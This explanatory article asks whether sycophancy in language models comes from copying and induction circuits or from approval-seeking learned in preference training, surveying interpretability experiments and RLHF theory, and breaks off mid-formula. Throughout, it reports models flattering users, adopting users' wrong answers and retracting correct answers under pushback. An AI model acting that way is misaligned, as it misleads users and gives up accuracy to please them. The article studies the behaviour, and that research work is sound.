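# Do copying and induction circuits explain sycophancy and stance mirroring in language models?

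## Sycophancy, attention heads and how causes are tested inside a model

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. There are two competing explanations. In the copying account, agreement comes largely from general mechanisms that repeat or continue whatever is in the prompt. In the approval-seeking account, it comes largely from training that rewarded responses people liked.

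*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model gives up a correct answer after reading a wrong opinion. For example, a model correctly picks (D), Helium, on a science question with four options, but picks (B), Hydrogen, when the experimenters add the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)". Ignorance doesn't explain the change, because the experimenters kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and still answered correctly when they swapped the letters or the texts of the options. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at least one wrong opinion overturned the answer on 32.8% of these questions.

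The wording of the prompts makes it hard to infer the cause from the behaviour. Both prompts end with the opening of the assistant's reply, "I believe the answer is (", and the model supplies only the letter. The user's sentence contains the same words followed by "B". A mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of those words and repeats what came next, regardless of who wrote them, would produce B (Hydrogen), and so would a model that had learned to please its users.

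Much larger commercial models also defer to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer a user suggested 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of those suggestions were correct, so the figures measure how readily the models adopt a suggestion, not how often they are wrong. Changing an answer is reasonable when the user has given a good reason, so Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available when the model answers. They count it as sycophantic when the model gives a bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

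### Behaviours that share the name

The Helium case is an instance of sycophantic agreement, in which a model that would otherwise answer correctly agrees with the user's wrong answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines this as y = c with c ≠ y*, where c is the user's claim, y is the model's response and y* is the true answer. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. If the claim is true, the same response counts as genuine agreement.

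Retreat under pushback looks similar, but the user's message may not contain an answer for the model to copy. In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and GPT-4 apologises and names India. This is content-free pushback, a challenge that names no alternative answer, so "India" cannot have come from the user's words. In the same test, Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

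A model can praise a user without changing its position. In the arithmetic example, it might add "You are brilliant" before a right or wrong answer. *Sycophantic Praise*, a 2026 evaluation, found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work.

Stance mirroring is the most loosely defined of these behaviours. The model adopts the user's opinion, framing or wording in open-ended text, whether or not a fact is at issue. Sharma and colleagues tested a version where one was. They asked assistants to analyse famous poems attributed to the wrong poet, and the assistants often wrote about John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's work even though they could identify Donne as the author when asked directly. More commonly no such fact is at issue, as when a user describes a quarrel with a colleague and the model bases its analysis on the user's account.

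Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Caving to a wrong answer after pushback averaged 2.13 and unwarranted praise 1.74. Reflecting the user's interpretation of a subjective matter without other viewpoints averaged 1.11, while mirroring the user's communication style averaged −0.27, or slightly non-sycophantic. Benchmarks that test different behaviours can also rank the same model differently. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which uses factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which uses open-ended advice. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 cover open agreement with a factual error and 16 cover the subtler slanting of an answer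 towards the user's opinion.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Every component in those layers reads the vector and adds something to it. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the Helium case, the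 relevant logits are those of four answer letters at the position just after the open bracket.

Feedforward blocks, which make up about half the components of a layer by count of steps, work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. They are therefore the only route by which the user's "(B)" can reach the place where the answer appears, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. What a head adds to the residual stream at position i is

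Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to i,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, W_OV is a matrix fixed in training, and the weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. The weights come from a different matrix:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ x(i) · W_QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d ],

where d is the size of the head. Here W_QK scores how well each position matches the current one, and the head reads mostly from the best matches. The QK circuit (for query and key) thus determines where a head reads, and the OV circuit (for output and value) determines what it writes once it has read.

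Much of the dispute over copying concerns this split. An induction head, the textbook copying component, needs both a QK circuit that puts the weight on whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and an OV circuit that raises the logit of the token found there. Other pairings could also produce the answer Hydrogen. A head might read from "(B)" because the surrounding sentence expresses a belief, and then copy the letter. Another might write no letter, only a marker for "the option this user favours" that later layers have to resolve. Showing that a head reads from the user's opinion therefore doesn't show that it copies. Even if it also raises the logit of B, the reason it read from that position remains open. A further complication is that by the middle layers x(j), the vector at the position of "(B)", holds more than the letter, since earlier heads have already added information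 from the surrounding text.

Training sets all these matrices in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote for each other. Post-training then makes it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good replies. Sharma and colleagues describe the usual method of preference optimisation, in which people choose between pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. Some developers replace some of the human judgements with judgements from AI systems. The approval-seeking account attributes sycophancy mainly to the preference stage, whereas the copying account attributes it to mechanisms that a base model would already need for predicting text.

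### The logit lens, patching, ablation and probes

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. When Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the four answer letters stayed near 25% each up to layer 16. From layer 17, the most likely letter was the correct one in the neutral run and the user's in the run with the opinion. The opinion may still have an influence before layer 17, because the lens detects only information that already has the form of an output token. It would miss a marker of the kind described above. Ferrando and colleagues note that in some models the lens fails to give plausible predictions at all.

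Patching tests for an effect directly. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from the other, and observes whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues took activity from the neutral run and inserted it into the run with the opinion. They scored the result by the gap Δ between the logit of the original answer and the logit of the user's answer:

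recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ neutral − Δ opinion).

In a made-up example, D leads B by 4 in the neutral run and trails it by 2 in the opinion run. A patch that leaves D ahead by 1 has a recovery of (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the neutral result. Patching the residual stream at the final position began to restore the correct answer around layer 12, well before the logit lens showed anything.

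The early effect might come from question answering in general, so the same team ran a control. They built a prompt with no opinion and swapped the answer letters of Helium and Hydrogen, which made B the right answer. The output again changes from D to B, but now because B is correct. Patching into this run had almost no effect until layer 17, so the early signal is specific to the opinion.

The direction of a patch affects what it can establish. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that moving activity from the good run into the bad one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the good answer, while the reverse tests whether the good answer depends on that component. In one worked example, the reverse direction picks out three components and the restoring direction only one, because the later component had already incorporated what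 the other two contributed. A patch can also carry several correlated pieces of information, or put a vector into a context where it would never naturally occur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats patching as strongest when combined with ablation, fresh prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

Ablation removes a component's output altogether, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. It is the natural test of a proposed remedy, since a developer who wants less sycophancy would have to switch something off. It is less precise than patching as evidence about mechanism. One head can serve several functions, and Chen and colleagues point out that zeroing it deletes all of them, while a patch between two prompts that differ only in the opinion leaves the shared computation in place. They therefore checked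 accuracy on neutral questions after each ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) reports the further objection that replacing outputs with either zeros or averages can put the model in states that no real text would produce. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair, so a head whose removal changes little may still contribute to the behavior in the intact model.

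A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, for instance to predict from one head's output which letter the user endorsed. If its accuracy is well above what it achieves on shuffled labels, the activity contains that information. But the model may not use it, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe establishes only a correlation.

Probes are still useful for comparing forms of sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained one probe on capitulation over facts and another on capitulation over opinions, then tested each on the other's cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the swapped probes scored 0.87 and 0.91 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. In Llama-3.1-8B they scored 0.70 and 0.61, down from 0.91 and 0.92 on the type of case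 they were trained on. Results about factual agreement in one model may therefore not carry over to opinions, or to another model.

Unlike a probe, steering tests causation, because the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the residual stream and observes which behaviour changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to raise the rate of praise with little effect on the rate of agreement, and vice versa. This is good evidence against a single internal switch for everything called sycophancy, but it does not show what each direction does in ordinary use.

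### What would count as copying

"Copying" has at least three meanings in this debate, and they lead to different predictions. The narrowest is repeating a token, as when a model answers "B" because "B" appeared in the prompt. Induction heads do this, and so does contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable merely because it occurred earlier. A broader meaning is repeating content in other words. If a user describes the answer as "the lightest and most abundant element" and the model then picks Hydrogen, it has adopted the user's meaning without copying the word or the answer's letter. The broadest meaning is continuing a pattern of dialogue. If people in the training text often concede when someone objects, a model that predicts text well will tend to concede after "Are you sure?", even though that question contains no specific answer to copy. An experiment that rules out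 token copying doesn't rule out the other two kinds. The broadest kind is the hardest to test, because a learned habit of conceding can look much like a learned habit of pleasing the user.

The two accounts also partly answer different questions, namely which components inside the model turn a user's opinion into the model's answer, and which stage of training created or strengthened those components. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, but that judgement is about training and is compatible with almost any mechanism. Preference training could, for example, have strengthened heads that the base model already used to track what a speaker had asserted. Copying circuits would then pass the user's opinion into the answer, and the reward for agreement would explain why that opinion affects the answer so strongly.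 "Approval-seeking" in this sense describes what training rewarded and does not require that the model want anything.

Researchers still disagree about how much of each form of sycophancy works through mechanisms that would repeat or continue the same text no matter who wrote it, and how much of its strength comes from training on approval.

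## The case that agreement is copying

On the copying account, a model that switches from Helium to Hydrogen after reading "I believe the answer is (B)" treats the user's sentence like any other text. Names and phrases recur in written language, and a word that followed certain other words once will often follow them again. A network trained to predict text therefore does better with circuits that raise the probability of whatever has already appeared. If those circuits are strong enough, the model will sometimes give the user's wrong answer instead of the right one, even if nobody ever rewarded it for agreeing.

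### The induction circuit

If a prompt contains "The answer is (B)" and later ends with "The answer is (", two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce "B".

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which reads mostly from the position just before the current one. At the position of "B", it reads from the open bracket and adds information about it to the residual stream. The vector at that position then encodes both that the current token is "B" and that the previous token was an open bracket.

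The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the final open bracket. Its QK circuit compares the current token with the traces that the previous-token head left at every earlier position. The trace at "B" matches, so the attention weight there is high. The OV circuit then uses the vector at "B" to raise the logit of the token B. A single-layer model can't do this, because another head has to write the traces first.

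Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) classifies a head as an induction head if it performs two steps, prefix matching and copying, on repeated strings of random tokens. This is a strict test because knowledge of English doesn't help predict random tokens. The same group, at Anthropic, first found the circuit in 2021 in small two-layer models.

The match may cover several recent tokens and not just the current one. This matters when a question lists its options as (A) to (D), because an open bracket precedes all four letters and a head that matches only the bracket would not favour B. A head that matches a longer stretch, such as "the answer is (", would find only the user's sentence. The circuit can therefore explain the Helium case only if the match extends over several tokens.

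Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at predicting text as it sees more of it. They suggested that the heads can complete a pattern even when the earlier text is only similar to the current text. They studied 34 models during training and saw induction heads form early, in the same short period in which in-context learning improved sharply. Removing the heads gave strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Normal training still produces induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

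A model may also repeat a user's answer in different words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found concept induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens. In a rare word such as "waxwing", which spans several tokens, a token-copying head reads from the next token to be copied, whereas a concept head reads from the end of the word, where the model has assembled its meaning. With its main token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B could no longer repeat nonsense strings but could still translate a list of words. Disabling its main concept heads instead made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy verbatim. When given a sentence to repeat with 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased it.

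Copying can therefore reproduce an answer in different words. But these tests used words and their translations or synonyms, so they don't show that the same heads could get from "the lightest and most abundant element" to "Hydrogen", which requires working out what a description refers to.

### Contextual entrainment

Induction relies on a repeat of the words that came before the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a cruder effect that occurs without such a repeat. They asked models simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, with and without a short text in front. The text was a true statement of the same kind (bananas are white inside), a true statement on another subject (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". All three kinds of text made a word they contained more probable as an answer.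 Without the added text, these words usually had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding it could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment. They found it in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models, one of them instruction-tuned.

The random word is the most informative condition because it is unrelated to mangoes and no text before it matches the wording of the question, so the induction circuit has no match to copy from. If "Promotion" becomes more likely merely because it appeared earlier, the letter or word that a user endorses should too.

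Meaning still affects the size of the boost. When the question was where Greece is, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". So a false opinion might be easier to copy than a true one. But the false statement was about Japan and the question was about Greece, so this differs from a case where a user is wrong about the subject of their own question.

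Niu and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by giving each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch and training the switches to suppress entrainment while turning off as few heads as possible. The search selected 36 heads for questions about capital cities, and between 3% and 11% of all heads for each of 15 types of question. When a distracting capital appeared in the prompt, it ranked about 38th on average among possible next tokens. Turning off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, most of the way back to its rank of about 1,757th without the added text. The model's recall of other facts changed little.

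Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of question and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. This would be a problem for the copying account, which relies on a general mechanism because people express opinions on every subject. Zheng and Shi (October 2026) tested this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They selected 80 heads using all 19 of their relation types together, then 80 for each type separately. The general set shared an average of about 33 heads with each single-type set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one single-type set.

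Zheng and Shi also measured how much of the correct answer's lead over the distractor returned when they switched heads off, where 1 means full recovery. The general set scored 1.46 and the single-type sets averaged 1.40, so both more than restored the lead. Heads that the single-type searches seldom selected scored 0.08. The sets were still somewhat specialised, as each worked best on the type of relation that had produced it. The general pattern also held in two other models of similar size, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence for a shared core, though it comes from fixed sentence templates with one-token answers. Induction heads can also match the repeated frame "The capital of ... is", so the selected sets may mix induction with entrainment.

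### From tokens to sentences

A model that sides with a user usually produces a sentence, not a single token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes once it has appeared in the prompt. For a context sentence c of |c| tokens placed before a question q, they define

E = (1/|c|) · Σ [ log π(c_i | c, q, c_<i) − log π(c_i | q, c_<i) ], summed over i from 1 to |c|,

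where π is the probability the model assigns, c_i is the i-th token of the sentence and c_<i stands for the tokens before it. The left-hand term scores the sentence as a reply when the prompt already contains it, and the right-hand term scores the same reply when the prompt holds only the question. On factual prompts the average over six models was 2.02. Since e^2.02 is about 7.5, a typical token of the sentence became roughly seven and a half times as probable.

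Liu and Chu tested 26 models from seven families and found the effect throughout, including in a version with survey opinions in place of facts. It also changed the answers that models gave when they wrote freely. For a question such as which country Tokyo is in, Llama-3.1-8B gave the following percentages of correct answers:

| Text before the question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
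| None | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| A true statement about something else ("Paris is part of France.") | 44.7 | 73.0 |
| A false statement about the subject ("Tokyo is part of France.") | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 75.4 | 80.8 |

The fall from 79.4% to 22.4% is among the best evidence for the copying account. It occurred in a base model, which has had no training on approval, and the prompt contained no user opinion to agree with. But the experiment can't show that the cause was copying in the narrow sense, because a model that interpreted "Tokyo is part of France" as the premise of an exercise would also answer France. The true statement about Paris is better evidence on this point, since it gives the model no reason to put Tokyo in a different country, and it still lowered the base model's score by 35 points.

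A small set of heads again accounted for much of the effect. Liu and Chu took the heads selected in at least half of their 16 relation-specific searches, which made up 2% to 4% of the heads in each model. Turning these off lowered average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, or from a factor of about 7.5 to about 3 per token. Turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, entrainment declined as models grew. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, it fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion when the context was a survey opinion. It also declined for true factual statements but rose slightly for false ones. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found the reverse in Cerebras-GPT, an older family of base models. From the smallest model (111 million parameters) to the largest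 (13 billion), the boost to a false answer's logit fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost to a random token rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The two studies differ in their models and in whether they scored a token or a sentence. It remains unclear whether larger models are less prone to copying false claims about the subject in question, which is the case closest to a user's wrong opinion.

### How a copied answer overtakes the right one

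Entrainment experiments compare the final scores with and without added text. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) instead tracked the model's answer through its layers. The prompts contained up to 40 labelled examples, such as sentences marked by sentiment, followed by a new item to label. The misleading version consistently replaced each class's label with that of another class.

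In GPT-J, an open base model with six billion parameters, the accuracy of logit lens predictions rose at about the same rate with correct and with misleading examples until layers 13 and 14, then diverged. After misleading examples, the later layers made the answers worse. The full model was right 37.4% of the time, and skipping everything after layer 16 raised that to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the late feedforward blocks raised it to 38.0%. So the damage came mainly from attention heads moving information out of the examples.

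Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item. Using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, they scored each head by its attention to those labels minus its average attention to the labels of other classes. When processing "beet", for example, a high-scoring head would attend to the false label "sport" that followed "tomato" and "garlic". These heads, called false induction heads, match by category, which is close to the looser form of induction that Olsson and colleagues had proposed.

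Setting the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts, averaged over 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Zeroing five random heads had hardly any effect. The five selected heads also raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label, while the average difference for random sets was about zero. Accuracy also fell in the late layers of ten other models, including three instruction-tuned ones. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of off-by-one addition, later found that previous-token heads and what it calls consolidation heads also help process false examples.

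This result appeals to the copying account because it shows that a model can get partway to the right answer and still give the wrong one when late heads copy from the prompt. That looks much like sycophantic agreement. But a user's single remark doesn't define a task the way forty consistent examples do, and continuing the pattern of those examples is arguably the correct response. Removing the five heads also left more than 60% of the gap in place. And in the Helium experiments of Chen and colleagues, the logit lens did not show the right answer leading in early layers and then losing that lead in later ones.

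### Copy suppression

Language models also contain attention heads that work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Because the model is predicting "love", the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained.

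Such heads oppose copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B with prompts that assert something false, for instance that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. Strengthening certain heads made the true answer more common, but when the prompt stated the truth, strengthening the same heads could suppress it. Whether a model repeats a user's error would then depend on the relative strength of copying and suppression, neither of which is affected by whether the claim is correct.

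Copying also seems to develop first. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of research models, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred Mary to John in only 31.7% of such sentences, worse than guessing. A set of heads was copying the repeated name. Changing the name those heads read at its first mention shifted their output towards the new name.

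The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model barely functioned at that stage, giving less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. Transplanting its mature parameters into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement by the end of training, depending on model size. Copying of this kind therefore exists long before anyone rates a model's replies. The result also suggests that later training could change how much a model agrees by weakening suppression, without building a new circuit. No experiment here tested that possibility on opinions.

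### When a copying boost changes the answer

A boost to the user's answer doesn't always change what the model says, because the answer still has to overtake the others. If p is the probability of the user's answer before the boost and copying multiplies its weight by k, the new probability is

p′ = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p).

This is the same as adding ln k to the answer's logit and leaving the other logits alone.

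In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, the user's wrong one 0.3 and the third 0.1. Tripling the weight of the user's answer raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, so the weights now add up to 1.6. Dividing by that total puts the user's answer at about 0.56 and the correct one at about 0.38, so the boost is enough to make the user's answer the most likely reply.

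If the model instead gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the user's answer 0.001, multiplying the user's by 100 gives it a weight of 0.1 out of a new total of 1.099, or a probability of about 0.09. The correct answer is still much more likely, at about 0.86. The user's answer becomes the more likely of the two only if k is larger than the ratio of their original probabilities, which is 2 in the first case and 950 in the second.

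Niu and colleagues reported boosts of 10 to 100 times, or 2.3 to 4.6 on the logit scale, while overcoming a ratio of 950 takes nearly 6.9. Copying at the measured strength can therefore flip an answer that the model weakly prefers, but not one that it strongly prefers. The Helium experiments don't show how strongly the model preferred its original answers, because a model can pass their checks against lucky guesses without a wide lead.

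Several boosts could combine. Because logits add, two independent 30-fold boosts would multiply to 900-fold, and a circuit that also lowered the correct answer's logit would need a smaller boost to change the answer. The 57-point fall in accuracy that Liu and Chu observed means either that the combined effect of a false statement can be very large or that many of the original answers had narrow leads. We can't tell which from accuracy figures alone. Sensitivity to the size of the lead doesn't distinguish the copying account from its rival either, because a learned tendency to defer would also overturn narrow leads more easily.

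### Predictions of the copying account

Copying circuits form while a model is learning to predict text, so base models should already side with opinions in the prompt. Post-training should then change agreement only to the extent that it changes copying. Liu and Chu found that added text lowered accuracy by 31.9 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but by only 9.5 in the instruction-tuned version, averaged over three kinds of context. If copying is the main cause of sycophancy, the tuned model should on the whole be the less sycophantic of the two. If a model's agreement rose in post-training while its entrainment fell, the rise would need another explanation.

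If agreement is copying, it should also depend on shared words. For the induction circuit, the effect should shrink when the user's phrasing no longer matches the opening of the model's reply. For entrainment, the phrasing shouldn't matter as long as the answer itself appears somewhere. For concept induction heads, a synonym or translation of the answer should be enough. All three mechanisms should fail when the user only describes the answer, and none explains the effect of content-free pushback.

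A mechanism that copies tokens should work the same way whoever is speaking. "I believe the answer is (B)", "My neighbour believes the answer is (B)" and a stray "(B)" in a quoted document should have similar effects if the surrounding words match equally well. Even "I doubt that the answer is (B)" should raise the probability of B somewhat. False statements produce more entrainment than true ones, so some influence of meaning is compatible with the account, but a large and consistent difference between speakers would count against it. Shapira and colleagues test this by varying the source of an assertion and how reliable the prompt makes that source appear.

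If agreement is copying, the heads that carry a user's opinion should largely be known copying heads. To test this, researchers can score every head for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, or search for entrainment heads using prompts that contain no opinions. They can then compare the results with the heads that restore the correct answer when patched in a sycophantic run. In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, so three or four in common would be far more than expected by chance. Finding no overlap would rule out only the simplest version of the account, in which the circuits that repeat random strings also repeat opinions.

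## The case that agreement is learned approval-seeking

The approval-seeking account holds that a model that reads "I believe the answer is (B)" answers Hydrogen because siding with users earned reward during training. If raters tend to prefer replies that side with the user, training makes such replies more likely, including false ones. Sharma and colleagues credit Ajeya Cotra with raising the general worry in 2021, and looked for the cause of sycophancy in the data that developers train on.

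### What raters reward

They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ α_i · φ_i ), summed over the features,

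where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. φ_i is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are level, and α_i is the weight that the regression learns for that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, a single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. The regression doesn't show whether agreement or truthfulness matters more when the user is wrong.

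Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes children hyperactive. They compared convincing replies that endorsed the misconception with truthful replies that either simply denied it ("That seems wrong to me") or corrected it with an explanation. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than the simple denial 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

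The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement because it compares a persuasive paragraph with a single unexplained sentence. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies give arguments. But the replies endorsing the misconceptions still had an advantage, because a model instructed to deceive wrote them and each was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another preference model. The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions and weren't allowed to look anything up, so some may have been fooled. Fooled raters reward convincing falsehoods whether or not the user believes them, but the approval-seeking account requires raters who reward siding with the user.

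More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is modest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies in three human preference datasets by how much they validated the user's claim. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

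| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement involves claims that deserved it. Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters, who are users of an open website, favoured validation most strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no preference for agreement. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. To learn to agree only with valid claims, the model would have to distinguish them from invalid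 ones during training.

Part of the pressure may come from AI judges instead of people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than under criteria that played those values down. The effect was small, even though the team had picked values likely to produce one.

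### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A six-point preference seems too small to make a model abandon answers it would otherwise get right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation can turn a slight tilt in the reward into a large change in behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the standard training objective, which is to find the response probabilities π that maximise

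E_π[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the learned reward for reply y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model as it enters this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty coefficient 1/β sets the cost of moving, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The exact solution for each prompt is

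π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimised model is the starting model with every reply reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

Their first theorem follows from this. For any bounded measure g of a reply's behaviour,

E_π_β[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀( g, e^(βr) ) / Z.

If g is 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false claim and 0 for one that doesn't, sycophancy increases exactly when endorsements are overrepresented among the high-reward replies of the starting model. For a yes-or-no behaviour like this, the result can be written in terms of odds:

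odds of agreement after training = odds before × m₁/m₀,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over the rest.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and the penalty coefficient is 0.25, so β is 4. This multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, and raises them to about 1.85, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time. Halving the penalty coefficient would multiply the original odds by e⁴ and bring agreement to about 93%.

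When optimisation is weak (β is small enough), sycophancy increases if the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over the prompts, is positive (Theorem 2). Under strong optimisation, extreme rewards matter more, and a few corrections with very high rewards can make sycophancy decrease instead. Theorem 3 gives a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The change in behaviour is N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) ), where U is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the given reply.

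Theorem 4 connects the reward to the raters. It assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability F(r(y) − r(y′)), where F is an increasing function, usually the σ defined above. The theorem uses a bias statistic,

B = average of F⁻¹( P(agreeing reply preferred) ),

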